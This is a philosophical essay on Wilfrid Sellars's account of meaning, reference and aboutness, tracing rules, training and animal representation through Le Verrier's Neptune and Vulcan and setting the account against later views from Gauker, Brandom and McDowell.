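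Sellars holds, in a passage the Stanford entry quotes, that a true proposition is one that is "correctly assertible", meaning assertible in accordance with the rules for its words and whatever further information those rules require. Different rules give different varieties of truth, including empirical, mathematical, legal and moral truth. Arithmetic is an easy case. O'Shea discusses a sentence that looks relational, "'II + II = IV' corresponds to the fact that 2 + 2 = 4." Sellars divides it into a classification and an endorsement. The classification is that "II + II = IV"s are •2 + 2 = 4•s, and the endorsement is that •2 + 2 = 4•s are correctly assertible, which in arithmetic means, with some qualifications, that they are provable. It isn't plausible that someone who says this is reporting a connection between ink marks and a fact outside language.

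For Sellars, whether a claim is correctly assertible depends partly on information the speaker may not have. If "correctly assertible" meant only "reasonable to assert at the time", some mistakes would count as truths. In 1860 Le Verrier had good reasons to say that a planet was disturbing Mercury, much like his earlier reasons for saying that a planet was disturbing Uranus. But he was wrong about Mercury, and his claim was not correctly assertible given the further information that nothing of the right size is there.

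If information has to be true, the explanation is circular. This would be a problem if Sellars were trying to define "true" for someone with no idea of truth, but he can aim for less and rely on the rules for particular words. The rule for "red" permits us to call a tomato red if it is red, and we can state that rule without mentioning truth. When we call a statement "true", we add that it meets whatever standard applies to it. "True" therefore doesn't name a single relation, since the standards for "This is red" and "2 + 2 = 4" have so little in common.

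The rule for "red", however, involves tomatoes, and Sellars accepts that following it ties people's words to red things. In a summary that O'Shea quotes, Sellars agrees with Wittgenstein that referring is not a factual relation of this kind, but adds that a term can refer only if it stands in some relations that are factual. For ordinary descriptive words, O'Shea credits Sellars with a causal theory of reference in addition to his analysis of what we state when we say that a word refers. The connections between tokens and things that Sellars called picturing are part of that causal account.

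So in one sense Sellars has postponed the relation. If we keep asking what makes it correct to say that Venice is the Queen of the Adriatic, or that a planet disturbs Uranus, we will come to a city and a planet, and to the ways people's words depend on them. A defender of the relational account might say that this dependence is all he meant by "reference". His disagreement with Sellars about Neptune would then be partly about where to use the word, though philosophers such as John McDowell think it is about more than that. But the dependence can't be what we report when we say what "und" means or what Le Verrier was thinking of when he thought of Vulcan, because in those cases there is no object for the words or thoughts to depend on. It also passes the substitution test, so it doesn't capture how Le Verrier was thinking of Neptune before anyone had seen it in the right place and recognised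 it as a planet.

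## 1969–1981: rules, training and the representations of animals

By the early 1970s Sellars was explaining meaning, reference and truth by rules for the use of words. He had known since 1954 that explaining them this way threatens a regress. Suppose that learning to use "red" means learning to obey the rules for "red". To obey a rule, and not just happen to do what it requires, a person has to understand it. But someone who can't yet use words can't understand "Call a thing red only if it is red". We would first have to teach her the language the rule is stated in, and that language has rules too. If using words always meant obeying rules, nobody could learn a first language.

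It isn't enough for a speaker to do what the rules require, whether or not she knows them. That condition is weaker than obedience, but it is too weak, because things can conform to a law without being correct. A dropped piece of chalk does what the law of falling bodies requires, but its fall isn't correct. Nor did Le Verrier regard Mercury's departure from the path predicted by Newton's theory as a mistake by the planet.

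Sellars looked for a middle case between fitting a pattern by accident and fitting it on purpose, and found it in the dance of the honeybee. Bees don't intend their steps to form a pattern, but they dance as they do because dancing that way helped earlier bees. Behaviour of this kind, which Sellars calls pattern-governed, fits a pattern because selection or training has strengthened the tendency to fit it and weakened the tendency not to. The creature need not have the pattern in mind.

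Reasoning raises a similar regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895 and Koons and Sachs retell. If we need the premise "If Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal" to get from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is a mammal", we seem to need another "if" sentence to get from those two premises to the conclusion. We will go on adding premises for ever unless at some point we simply draw the conclusion. Sellars imagines one man who thinks "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men". Another man reflects that he is entitled to the first statement and that this entitles him to the second, so he makes it. Both produce the same two sentences in the same order, but only the first man infers one from the other, while the second is reasoning about what he is allowed to say.

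### Clocks, mourners and parents

Sellars's "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969) distinguishes two sorts of rule to account for how a speaker's words can be correct or incorrect when she has no rule in mind. An ought-to-do is a rule about what an agent should do, such as keep promises, and following that rule requires knowing what a promise is. An ought-to-be is a rule about how things should be. Akagi's *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (2009) quotes Sellars's example "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour", which a clock can satisfy without understanding anything. Ought-to-bes also apply to people. For example, we ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, even though we can't feel sympathy on purpose.

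Sellars thinks that the rules that give words their meaning are mostly ought-to-bes rather than rules of action. A shopper who sees a ripe tomato doesn't decide to take it to be red. Similarly, in an example of Sellars's, someone can choose to check the next room for a burglar, but she can't choose whether to take it that one is there. Drawing a conclusion isn't an action in this sense either. If every use of language were an action, the thinking that guides our actions would have to happen outside language, and words would only be instruments for expressing thoughts that already had content. That is close to Chisholm's view, so Sellars has good reason to insist that much of our speech is not action.

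An ought-to-be implies an ought-to-do for somebody. If clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, clockmakers ought to adjust the ones that don't. Parents and other trainers have the same role in language. They reason that children ought to respond to red things with "red", and that they themselves ought therefore to do whatever is likely to bring this about. By acting on this ought-to-do, they bring the child to satisfy the ought-to-be. So the rule helps to explain why she says "This is red", even though only her parents have thought about it.

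This gives Sellars the standard of correctness that his robot lacked. A child who calls a green tomato red goes wrong in the same way as a clock that strikes at ten past the hour. If she called certain boulders triangles every time she saw them, she would have a settled habit, but not the one her parents were trying to teach her.

The parents, however, need to understand the rules, so they must already have a language, which they learned from their own parents. This series can't go back for ever. Sellars's remark that patterns can arise by natural selection as well as by training suggests that it might have begun with signals that nobody taught. He doesn't describe how creatures got from there to teaching. The hard part to explain is the intermediate stage, when some creatures correct others but can't yet say what was wrong. But correcting can be pattern-governed too, as it presumably is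 when a cat cuffs a kitten for biting, so the regress doesn't show that such a stage is impossible.

### From noises to criticism

A child starts by making noises that sound like words. Her parents may report that she said "This is a book", but Sellars says that at this stage they are calling her noises words only "by courtesy and anticipation". The noises become meaningful words once she has learned how they function, though she may not know that there are any rules. By then she says "book" when she sees one, avoids saying that it is both raining and not raining, goes from "lightning" to "shortly thunder", and raises her hand after saying that she will.

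Later she learns to talk about talk. She can recognise a remark as a "2 + 2 = 4" much as she recognises a table, and she can notice that something her brother said doesn't follow. After being trained and criticised herself, she can now train and criticise other people and herself. She can even propose new standards, as Einstein did for "simultaneous".

Sellars warns against picturing a child's language learning as a layer cake, with words for things at the bottom, then "not" and "and", and words about words at the top. The child works on all of these at once, and each advance is more like several abilities coming together. He has to say this because, on his view, a child who could respond to books but could not infer or do anything as a result would not yet be reporting that there was a book.

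Such a child would be like the parrot that squawks "This is red" at tomatoes. Training alone can't distinguish speaking from parroting, since the parrot's owner may have worked as hard as any parent. The squawk even comes under an ought-to-be, because the owner thinks the bird ought to produce it for tomatoes and not for cucumbers. But the parrot lacks the rest of the pattern, so its "red" has little in common with ours except the sound and the occasion. Koons and Sachs class the parrot with thermometers and iron that rusts in water, as what Brandom calls a reliable differential responder.

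A bigger stock of drilled sentences wouldn't be enough either, because Sellars includes in the pattern what Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on, which lets a speaker deal with new sentences. But patterns can be more or less complete, so a child probably doesn't start speaking at any single moment, and a toddler with ten words is still partly like a parrot.

The ought-to-bes also help with a difficulty for inferentialism, the view that content depends chiefly on what counts as a reason for what. The difficulty is that people call tomatoes red without inferring it from anything. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, treats words like "red" as a challenge that any such view has to meet, and turns to Sellars for the answer. The same sort of rule can cover both a response to a tomato and an inference from "red" to "coloured", so both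 can belong to a single role.

### Rats, maps and triangles

Sellars came to think that the account described so far was too strict. It seems to imply that a creature needs trainers who can talk before anything in it can be about anything, so a deer that runs from a forest fire would have no thought of fire. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellars’ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation*, traces the change in Sellars's view to *Naturalism and Ontology*, which introduced the general idea of a representational system. Sellars (1981) then applied the idea to animals in *Mental events*, a paper for a 1980 symposium in Detroit.

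A representational system represents objects as being a certain way. To do this, it needs something that stands for an object and a way to show what the object is like, but it doesn't need a subject and a predicate. O'Shea illustrates this with Jumblese, Sellars's imaginary language, in which the style of a name shows what the thing is like, as bold and italics did for the tomato and the table. Such a name has what Sellars calls propositional form because it both picks out a thing and characterises it, so it can be wrong. The circle for a town on a map also has propositional form.

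Logical form also requires signs for words such as "not", "if" and "all", which the map lacks. The map can show where Chicago is, but it has no separate way to show that Chicago is not in Ohio, or that all big cities have airports. Sellars holds that a representation can be true or false without having logical form, so he can allow that animals represent things truly or falsely without supposing that they have anything like a word for "if".

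Sellars calls maps parasitical, since they represent only because people can use them. An animal, by contrast, makes and uses its own maps. According to Akagi, an animal's inner state must meet two conditions to be a map of a place. It must be similar in structure to the place, and it must be connected with the animal's other states and its movements so that together they amount to a strategy for finding the place.

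Sellars considers a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. He doesn't think the leaping shows that the rat represents anything as a triangle. For the rat to do so, the state that makes it leap would also have to lead to another state that counted as a primitive representation of the thing as three-sided or as having pointed edges. This is the test the parrot failed, adapted for a creature without words.

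Akagi interprets Sellars as saying that the rat has •this is triangular•s but no •triangular•s. It is hard to see how a state could do the job of the sentence if nothing in the rat did the job of the word. Sellars's remarks on translating "oder" offer a simpler answer. The rat's state is like our "This is triangular" in what prompts it but unlike it in most other ways, and whether that is enough to classify it as a •this is triangular• depends on why we are comparing them.

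Sometimes no word of ours has a role similar to that of an animal's representational state. The rat might treat triangles and arrowheads alike and respond to both only by leaping. Sellars accepts this and calls dot quotation "merely a useful dodge". In such cases we have to describe what leads to the state and what the state leads to.

### Smoke and fire

Sellars uses smoke and fire to show what logical form adds. In an inference that he calls Humean, after David Hume's account of the association of ideas, one representation simply follows another:

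- Smoke here.
- Fire nearby.

An inference that he calls Aristotelian also uses a general statement that connects them:

- If there is smoke anywhere, there is fire near it.
- There is smoke here.
- So there is fire nearby.

Imagine that a deer and a forest ranger smell the same smoke. The deer goes from a state that represents smoke here to one that represents fire nearby, and it runs. Each state has propositional form, but nothing in the deer represents the connection between them. The connection is just the deer's tendency to go from one to the other. The ranger may think of fire just as quickly and from just the same sort of habit. But she can also represent the connection. If *S(p)* says that there is smoke at a place *p*, and *F(p)* that there is fire near it, she accepts

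∀p (S(p) → F(p))

This lets her reason in other directions. If she knows that there is no fire near the hot spring, she can infer that the white cloud above it isn't smoke. If she finds a place *c* where *S(c)* is true and *F(c)* is false, she can infer that the general statement is false and look for a better one. A deer's habit would also fade if it kept meeting smoke without fire, but the deer would not be rejecting a claim, as the ranger would.

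Animals can manage something like "if" and "not" without signs for them. Koons and Sachs cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks a chimpanzee can imagine what would happen if she tugged hard at a stick, without tugging it. Tomasello regards these operations as procedures the animal carries out, not things it represents. Sellars's robot of 1960, by contrast, could print a general statement about lightning and thunder. It therefore has at least a beginning of logical form by the standard of "Mental Events", which the deer lacks.

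The deer can also represent something that doesn't exist, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan. If the smoke comes from a film crew's smoke machine, the deer represents a fire when there is none. A relational account would have to find something for the deer's state to be related to. For Sellars, the state is a •fire nearby• because of what normally leads to it and what it makes the deer do. Still, no deer could have thought of Vulcan, because Le Verrier's reasons for believing in it included a law about all bodies and a calculation of how Mercury would move if nothing else were pulling it.

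### What the community still contributes

Sellars's readers disagree about whether the deer in front of the smoke machine has gone wrong in a normative sense. Koons and Sachs would say it hasn't. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly will suffer for it, but it hasn't broken a rule, and no other bird will criticize it. Someone who infers that a thing is a mammal because it is a fish is wrong by a standard others can hold her to, even if the mistake never harms her. In their view, norms begin when creatures can state their habits of inference and argue about them.

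Akagi thinks that norms of a weaker kind begin earlier. Ought-to-bes apply to pattern-governed behaviour, so rats, bees and clocks can satisfy them or fail to. This is closer to what Sellars wrote in 1969 and 1974, and it would be odd to say that the deer represents a fire if its state couldn't be mistaken. But clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour because people want them to, and nobody needs to want anything from a wild deer. A Sellarsian's best option here is probably to borrow from Millikan. Deer go from smoke to fire because smoke usually came from a fire, so when there is no fire, the deer's state fails to do what such states are for. The state is then mistaken without the deer being at fault, which Koons and Sachs could accept.

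On the 1981 view, a creature can have states that are about things without having a language, a trainer or companions. We use words from our own language to say what those states are about, but that is a fact about our descriptions. Human words still require a community, because children learn the words' roles from other people. The practice of asking whether an inference is good requires one too. Nobody could have thought of Neptune in Le Verrier's sense without both the words and this practice.

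Koons and Sachs count this as an advantage over Brandom, who explains content by the commitments and entitlements that speakers give one another and so has trouble explaining the content of animals' states. Akagi reports Brandom's quip that by 1979 Sellars had passed from his "mature" phase into his "meshuga" one. The quip reflects a serious worry. Sellars had insisted that to call a state knowledge is to place it among things that people can justify, and that no causal description does this, but he now seemed to put a rat's causal states in the same class as sentences. Akagi replies that we can use the sentence "This is triangular" to classify a rat's state without supposing that the rat could defend it. That seems right, and we make the same allowance for a child who uses words correctly but hasn't yet learned to give reasons.

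### Who does the classifying

When we call Le Verrier's thought a •Vulcan• thought, we are classifying it, and classifying a thought is itself thinking about something. Sellars may therefore seem to explain what one thought is about by relying on a second thought that is about the first. If the second thought also needs a classifier, the result is an infinite regress.

Sellars can answer that things belong to kinds whether or not anyone classifies them. Gold was gold before there were chemists, and the people in the story of Jones were thinking before Jones had a word for it. Le Verrier's thought was a •Vulcan• thought because of its role in his reasoning. A biographer who says so has a thought about Le Verrier, and that thought also has its content because of its role, without anyone having to classify it first.

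Training complicates this account, because the role of a child's word depends on what is correct, and that depends on rules her parents have in mind. A father who smiles when his daughter says "red" has already counted her noise as a •red•. His thoughts therefore help to explain how her word got its meaning, and Chisholm could say he had maintained this from the start. Sellars would agree that her word depends on her father's thoughts but deny that this makes those thoughts a special case, since they too have their content through their roles, which he owes to earlier trainers. Before "Mental Events", the series of trainers seemed to start from creatures that represented nothing. If animals already have representations, the first trainers had something to build on, although we still don't know how they did it.

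The objection is stronger when it concerns how alike two roles must be. Sellars lets this depend on the purposes of whoever is comparing them, and having a purpose is another case of aboutness. He can say that the purposes only select among real likenesses, as a farmer and a geologist sort the same soils differently. But then he has to accept that there is often no precise answer to what a state is about, apart from somebody's reasons for asking. He must also be able to do without dot quotes. Akagi calls dot-quoted expressions promissory notes, because anyone who uses one relies on the role being something that can be spelled out.

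### Dogs, firewood and other people

In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, Gauker (2025), who wrote his dissertation under Sellars, doubts that anyone could spell out the roles of most words. He asks which moves are supposed to give "dog" its meaning. We may go from "This is a dog" to "This is an animal", but we may do the same with "cat". We can't go from "This is a friendly, furry animal that yelps and growls" to "This is a dog", because it might be a fox. He also doubts that we may say "That is a dog" whenever we are looking at a dog in sunlight, since the dog may look like a sheep and we may get only a glimpse of it. A person who feels like petting a dog and says "This is a dog" doesn't have to pet it.

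These examples show that no short list of required moves will define "dog". Sellars, though, thought of the rules chiefly as constraints. Someone who has called an animal a dog must not also call it a cat, and she should take the word back if the animal turns out to be a sheep. Perhaps no single constraint is unique to "dog", but the whole set is. But many of the constraints that separate dogs from cats, such as not expecting a dog to miaow, look like ordinary knowledge about animals, which people can lack and still mean dogs. If we leave those out, most of the difference between the two words comes from the animals that prompt them. The connection with actual dogs is then a larger part of the word's role than Sellars's talk of inference suggests.

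Gauker also argues that a complete list of rules would leave out what language is for. He imagines speakers who carefully distinguish dogs, horses and pigs, but may infer only "How very nice!" from any remark about them, which makes the distinctions useless. Sellars had considered a similar complaint in 1954, that comparing language to a game overlooks how it helps people find their way around and get what they need. Gauker finds Sellars's reply unsatisfactory, with some justification, since Sellars mostly said that it was a mistake to explain a sentence's meaning by its role in solving problems. "Mental Events" contains a better reply. There an inner state represents something only if it belongs to a strategy for getting about in the world, and inferring "How very nice!" from every remark doesn't help the speakers do that.

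But a person can find their way around alone, and Gauker mainly complains that Sellars neglects what people do together. Jones modelled thoughts on remarks that people make to nobody, such as the hungry man's "Here is something to eat". In class, Sellars used to describe himself arriving at a mailbox and exclaiming that he had forgotten to bring the letters. Gauker points out that such remarks achieve nothing. The hungry man could have eaten without speaking, but his remark would have been useful to a hungry companion who hadn't recognised the food. Gauker thinks Jones should have modelled thoughts on conversation. When a tourist asks Gauker the way to a church and he tells her, neither has to think about what the other intends. He suspects that Sellars avoided this model because he assumed that speaking to others involves ought-to-dos, which would bring back the regress.

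Gauker's own theory explains basic communication in terms of mental images, like those we use to put a tap back together, and treats talk of meaning as a way of regulating speech. A Sellarsian can accept his advice about Jones without accepting the theory of images. Asking and answering can be as pattern-governed as inferring, and a child learns to speak by exchanging remarks with her parents. Gauker replies that there are no rules for conversation to follow. If someone says that there is firewood stacked next to the white boulder, no rule settles what the hearer must do, because she will think about it first.

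Sellars doesn't need a rule for what the hearer does. If she has no reason to distrust the speaker, the remark can lead her to think that there is firewood next to the white boulder, and she deliberates by making further moves from that thought. If she is cold she may fetch some, and if she already has plenty she may stay where she is. She can now act as if she had seen the wood herself. Sellars's usual examples of how the world prompts our thoughts, such as seeing a penny or a red table, leave out learning from what others say, though that is how nearly everyone who has thought of Neptune came to think of it.

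## 1994–2026: whether thought must still be related to its objects

Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that reports with "of" let us draw on what other people say even when we don't share their words or their other beliefs. Suppose that late in 1846 Arago told an English colleague that Le Verrier had a moon. She would have been baffled until she remembered that this was his name for Neptune. She could then have told a friend, "Arago believes of Neptune that it has a moon", and the friend would have learned something about Neptune from Arago, even though he refused to use that name.

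Brandom describes a conversation as a game in which everyone keeps score on everyone else. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, and her hearers judge whether she is entitled to it, that is, whether she could defend it with reasons. But what follows from a claim depends on what we combine it with. Arago's remark implies nothing about Neptune unless we add that Neptune is the planet he calls Le Verrier. A hearer can therefore work out a claim's consequences by adding either only what the speaker believes or what the hearer believes.

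### Whose words follow "of"

Imagine that Clara has read that a printer invented bifocals. She has never heard of Benjamin Franklin, who was that printer. We can report her belief in either of these ways:

- Clara believes that the inventor of bifocals was a printer.
- Clara believes of Franklin that he was a printer.

Philosophers call the first report *de dicto*, because it gives what Clara would say, and the second *de re*, because it picks out the thing her belief concerns. Many have thought that the reports describe two kinds of belief, one relating Clara to a proposition and the other relating her to Franklin himself. Brandom thinks that Clara has a single belief and that the reports differ in who is responsible for the way they pick out the man. The first report uses Clara's own phrase, "the inventor of bifocals." In the second, the speaker substitutes "Franklin" and so commits himself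 to Franklin's being the inventor of bifocals, though Clara needn't agree and here has no opinion.

This explains why substitution works after "of" but not after "that". If Franklin is the man on the hundred-dollar bill, then Clara believes of the man on the hundred-dollar bill that he was a printer. Only the speaker needs to know whose face is on the bill. We can't make the same change after "that", because the words there have to fit what Clara would accept.

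"Of Franklin" doesn't mean "of the man I take to be Franklin". A speaker who thinks Thomas Jefferson invented bifocals may say that Clara believes of Jefferson that he was a printer. Even with good reasons, he is wrong, because Jefferson didn't invent them. Someone who says "It's raining" commits himself to a claim about the weather without talking about his commitments, and the same goes for someone who puts "Jefferson" after "of".

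In another of Brandom's examples, the historian Henry Adams believes that Franklin invented the lightning rod and that the inventor of bifocals did not, because he doesn't realise that Franklin invented bifocals. We can then say that Adams believes of Franklin both that he invented the lightning rod and that he didn't. Adams sounds confused, but he can't find the contradiction by reflecting on his beliefs, because it appears only when someone adds that Franklin invented bifocals.

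The American philosopher Saul Kripke described a harder case in 1979. Pierre grows up in Paris believing what he expresses by "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", without realizing it is the city he heard about in France. We can easily say that he believes of London both that it is pretty and that it isn't. But Kripke asked whether Pierre believes *that* London is pretty, and Brandom's account of "of" doesn't answer that question. Sellars's account of translation gives a partial answer. "Londres" is normally a •London•, but Pierre won't infer from a sentence containing one name to the corresponding sentence containing the other. Whether we should count both names as •London•s depends on whether we are explaining what he learned in Paris or predicting where he will take visitors.

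Sellars had already explained such shifts of description by saying that two senses can be materially equivalent. Brandom adds an explanation of who vouches for the equivalence and why people need it. For example, Arago's remark about the moon is useful to his colleague only if she can combine it with what she already believes about Neptune.

### Talk of objects without an explanation by objects

The report about Clara and Franklin passes both of Chisholm's tests. If she believes of Franklin that he was a printer, then there was such a man, and we may refer to him in any way we like. So the report states a relation between Clara and Franklin, and Brandom doesn't need to deny it.

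Brandom denies that this relation explains how Clara's belief comes to have content. On his account, the belief has its content because of what counts as a reason for it and what it is a reason for. For example, if a printer invented bifocals, that is a reason to conclude that someone who set type for a living understood something about lenses. A speaker who knows that Franklin was the inventor can restate the content of Clara's belief as a claim about Franklin. The speaker does this by adding that identity to her belief, without discovering a further connection in her mind that made it a belief.

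Knell (2008), in *A deflationist theory of intentionality?*, reads Brandom as giving a deflationary account of aboutness and compares it with deflationary theories of truth. According to those theories, "true" is useful because it lets us say things like "Everything Clara told me is true" without repeating it all. It doesn't name a property that explains why her remarks were successful. Similarly, on Knell's reading, we need "of" to connect one person's claims with another person's view of the world, and once we have described how we use it for that, there may be no further relation to discover.

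Existence needs separate treatment because a speaker who puts a name after "of" is committed to the existence of what it names. Brandom explains this commitment by connecting the name with other ways of specifying the thing. To say that a physical object exists is, roughly, to say that it is the same as something we could locate in a system of places and times that includes our own. Le Verrier gave Galle such a position for Neptune, and Galle found something there. No one could reliably find a planet where Le Verrier predicted Vulcan would be.

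In 1860 Le Verrier could have said, "Lescarbault believes of Vulcan that it is smaller than Mercury." We can't say this in Brandom's sense, because it would commit us to Vulcan's existence, so we have to say that Lescarbault believed *that* Vulcan was smaller than Mercury. But in ordinary English we can naturally say that the Greeks believed of Zeus that he threw thunderbolts. The word "of" has more than one use, and Brandom is making one of them more precise. The "of" in "a thought of Vulcan" has a different use. As Sellars thought, it introduces a sample, and the speaker isn't committed to the existence of anything the sample names.

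Brandom's account also raises a worry about objectivity. If each speaker uses his own beliefs to say which object Clara's belief is about, the object can seem to depend on the speaker. Brandom replies that all scorekeepers distinguish between what is so and what somebody takes to be so, though they disagree about where the difference lies. The speaker who mentioned Jefferson would withdraw his report if he read a biography of Franklin. The distinction is therefore built into the practice and doesn't depend on any one scorekeeper having the right score. But this shows only that we treat objects as determining what is correct. It leaves open how an object such as Neptune can help determine what a particular thought is about.

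A well-known example sharpens the problem. Suppose that no two spies are the same height. Anna reasons that the shortest spy is a spy, and she's right, though she has never met one. If the shortest spy is Ortcutt, Brandom's rule lets us say that Anna believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. Yet the police would learn nothing from questioning her. Brandom accepts that some beliefs are about their objects in a stronger way. A person has such a belief when she can pick out the object with a name or a word like "that", and not only with a description that happens to fit it. Anna would have one if she watched Ortcutt copy documents and thought "That man is a spy", and the police would then have reason to question her.

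### A red cube in plain view

John McDowell starts from thoughts like Anna's second one in *Having the world in view* (1998), three lectures that he gave in 1997 and reprinted in a 2009 book of the same name. He was Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, where Sellars had also taught. McDowell agrees with Sellars that perceiving involves concepts and that a bare sensation can't justify a belief. But in the third lecture, "Intentionality as a Relation", he rejects Sellars's view that aboutness is never a relation between a thought and an object.

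McDowell builds on Sellars's interpretation of Immanuel Kant. Kant used "intuition" for a representation that presents an individual thing directly, in contrast to a concept, which can apply to many things. Sellars thought Kant had used the word both for sensations, which involve no concepts, and for representations that do involve concepts, which we can express with a phrase like "this red cube". Unlike the sentence "This is a red cube", that phrase doesn't claim anything, but it gives us something to make claims about.

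McDowell keeps the second kind of intuition and makes the cube essential to it. When a woman sees a red cube on a table, the cube itself is present to her. If she thinks "That red cube is near the edge", her thought has its content partly because she is related to that very cube. If she is hallucinating and there is no cube, she cannot have a thought with that kind of content, though it may seem to her that she is thinking about a particular cube in front of her.

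McDowell can therefore keep the first two of the three claims that gave rise to the problem of aboutness for perceptual thoughts. Thinking of this cube is a relation, and the relation requires a cube. He gives up the third claim in this case, because the hallucinating woman isn't thinking of a particular cube that happens not to exist.

McDowell denies that seeing a cube and hallucinating one must have the same content just because the subject can't tell them apart, even if she would say exactly the same thing in both cases. A visitor may be unable to tell identical twins apart, but they are still two people. Her inability to tell that she is hallucinating is a limit on what she knows, and it needn't mean that she sees no more of the world when the cube is there.

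There is also a positive reason to bring the cube into the thought. Suppose Anna and Ben are in different rooms, each looking at a red cube on a table, and the cubes look exactly alike. Each thinks "That cube is hollow", for the same sort of reason, and is ready to pick the cube up and shake it. Anna's cube is hollow and Ben's is solid, so her thought is true and his is false. If we describe only the general pattern of prompts, inferences and actions, the two thoughts have the same role, and both are •that cube is hollow• thoughts. But they couldn't differ in truth if both were the same claim about the same object, so something must distinguish them.

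The Sellarsian can describe the roles more finely. A word like "that" has a general role, which Anna's and Ben's thoughts share, but each use of it also has a place in one person's dealings with one thing. Brandom explains how a use of "that" becomes available for reasoning. Anna can't just repeat the word later, because by then she may be looking at something else. To keep talking about the same thing, she has to continue with "it", as in "That cube is hollow, so it will float". "It" gets its reference from the earlier "that", and a chain of such words can run through a whole conversation.

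This explains why Anna's later remarks concern the same cube as her first one, but not why the chain began with her cube rather than Ben's. To explain that, we have to mention the object she was looking at, and for thoughts of this kind McDowell seems right that a specification of the role includes a particular object. Sellars could still say that "a •that red cube• thought" classifies Anna's thought, but the classification leaves out something we need in order to know whether she was right.

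### A relation from inside the language

McDowell thinks philosophers often ask for the wrong kind of explanation of aboutness. They want to stand outside everything we say and think and find a connection between words and objects that doesn't already involve meaning. He calls this a sideways-on view. Some philosophers want it because they think only the natural sciences describe what is real, but McDowell explains Sellars's mistake differently.

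Sellars knew that meaning involves norms, so he tried to describe it from within the practice of giving reasons. McDowell thinks he went wrong by supposing that, within that practice, we can relate words only to other words. Sellars thought a relation between a word and a thing outside language was a matter of causes and habits, like the picturing done by his robot. Such a relation has no standard of correctness, so he thought it couldn't be what we state when we say what a word means. According to McDowell, Sellars never properly considered that a relation to an object could itself have normative import.

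McDowell appeals to a way of using Tarski's work on truth that the American philosopher Donald Davidson had developed. The idea is to write down a small number of statements about the parts of a language and derive from them the conditions under which each sentence is true. For a scrap of German, we might have:

1. "Neptun" refers to Neptune.
2. "Ist blau" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is blue.
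3. A name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

From these it follows that "Neptun ist blau" is true if and only if Neptune is blue. The first statement relates a German word to a planet. The second relates a predicate to blue things, without mentioning any such object as blueness. To deal with "und" we add a rule for whole sentences:

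4. "A und B" is true if and only if "A" is true and "B" is true.

Sellars had used "und" to show that "means" can't always relate a word to an object. The theory is consistent with that point, since it also posits no object called Conjunction and gives "und" a different kind of clause from the one it gives "Neptun". So the case of "und" doesn't show that a name isn't related to its bearer.

The relation in the first statement is harmless because nobody has to explain it separately in causal terms before using the theory. We test the whole theory by asking whether it makes sense of what German speakers say and do. The relation also matters to correctness. If someone asserts "Neptun ist blau" and Neptune isn't blue, he is mistaken, and according to the theory he is mistaken because of the planet's colour.

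Sellars accepted that "'Neptun ist blau' is true" and "Neptune is blue" are equivalent. His followers can therefore accept all four statements and ask whether they are enough for McDowell's purpose. Suppose we replaced the first with "'Neptun' refers to the planet disturbing Uranus", which is equally true because Neptune is that planet. We could then derive that "Neptun ist blau" is true if and only if the planet disturbing Uranus is blue. This is also correct, but it is a bad guide to what a German means by the sentence, because a schoolchild in Bremen may know what "Neptun" means without knowing anything about Uranus.

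If we want the theory to give the meanings of the German words, we have to choose "Neptune" for the right-hand side because it has the right role. McDowell had argued in the 1970s that we can show a name's sense by choosing one way of stating its reference over another. To a Sellarsian, this looks like using "Neptune" as a sample. The statement about "Neptun" then says which planet the word refers to, and our choice of "Neptune" shows how Germans use the word. McDowell is right about what the statement says, and Sellars can explain why one true way of stating the reference is better than another.

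A second reply concerns norms. Sellars's ought-to-bes already connect words with things. "People ought to respond to red things with 'red'" states what is correct, and it mentions both a word and things that aren't words. So it seems unfair to say that he saw no way for a relation between words and objects to have normative import. He made the narrower claim that a statement like "'Rot' means red" doesn't report that relation. Still, his rules connect "red" with red things in general, whereas McDowell is interested in how Anna's thought is connected with one red cube and Ben's with another.

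Sellars also gave sensations a further role, which McDowell rejects. Sellars thinks that when the woman sees the cube, her sensation guides her towards "this red cube" without giving her a reason for it. If she hallucinates, a similar sensation can lead her to the same words, which helps explain why the two episodes seem alike. McDowell has called these sensations "idle wheels". On his view, the cube itself guides her thinking, because it is in plain sight, and putting a sensation between the two risks bringing back the Given that Sellars wanted to get rid of. *McDowell's Radicalization of Kant's Account of Concepts and Intuitions* defends Sellars's more modest revision of Kant, which separates the two meanings of "intuition" and keeps both. The hallucination gives some support to Sellars, because an absent cube can't explain why the woman thinks of red cubes and not of green pyramids.

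### Neptune, Vulcan and an empty table

When Challis observed Neptune in the summer of 1846, he didn't know what it was. Suppose he thought, "That star is faint." McDowell can say that the thought was about Neptune because Neptune was what Challis was looking at, even though he took it for a star. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), McDowell separates having a thing in view from recognising what kind of thing it is. A person can have a cardinal in plain view whether or not she can tell that it is a cardinal. Similarly, Challis could be mistaken about what the point of light was and still have it in view to think about.

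Sellars would classify Challis's thought as a •that star• thought and then add what had prompted it. This seems correct but slightly roundabout. If we want to know which thing Challis was thinking about, the planet in his telescope is a better answer than a description of his concepts, because most of those concepts would have led us to a star.

Le Verrier had never looked at Neptune and thought "that one". His early thoughts depended on the description of a body pulling Uranus off course. McDowell's argument about the cube doesn't apply to those thoughts, and McDowell doesn't need to say that they would have lacked content if Neptune hadn't existed. So his account leaves much of the history of Neptune's discovery for another account to explain. Brandom can say that Le Verrier already believed of Neptune that it was disturbing Uranus, and that we, rather than Le Verrier, are responsible for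 using the name "Neptune".

Vulcan is more awkward for McDowell's account if we extend it from "that cube" to names. On the extended account, once astronomers had found Neptune, thoughts using its name depended on the planet as Anna's thought depends on her cube. Vulcan doesn't exist, so Le Verrier only seemed to himself to be having thoughts of that kind when he used its name. This is hard to accept, because he calculated with the name for seventeen years and drew conclusions that did follow, such as that Vulcan would sometimes cross the sun, and a conclusion can't follow from something that only seems to be a thought.

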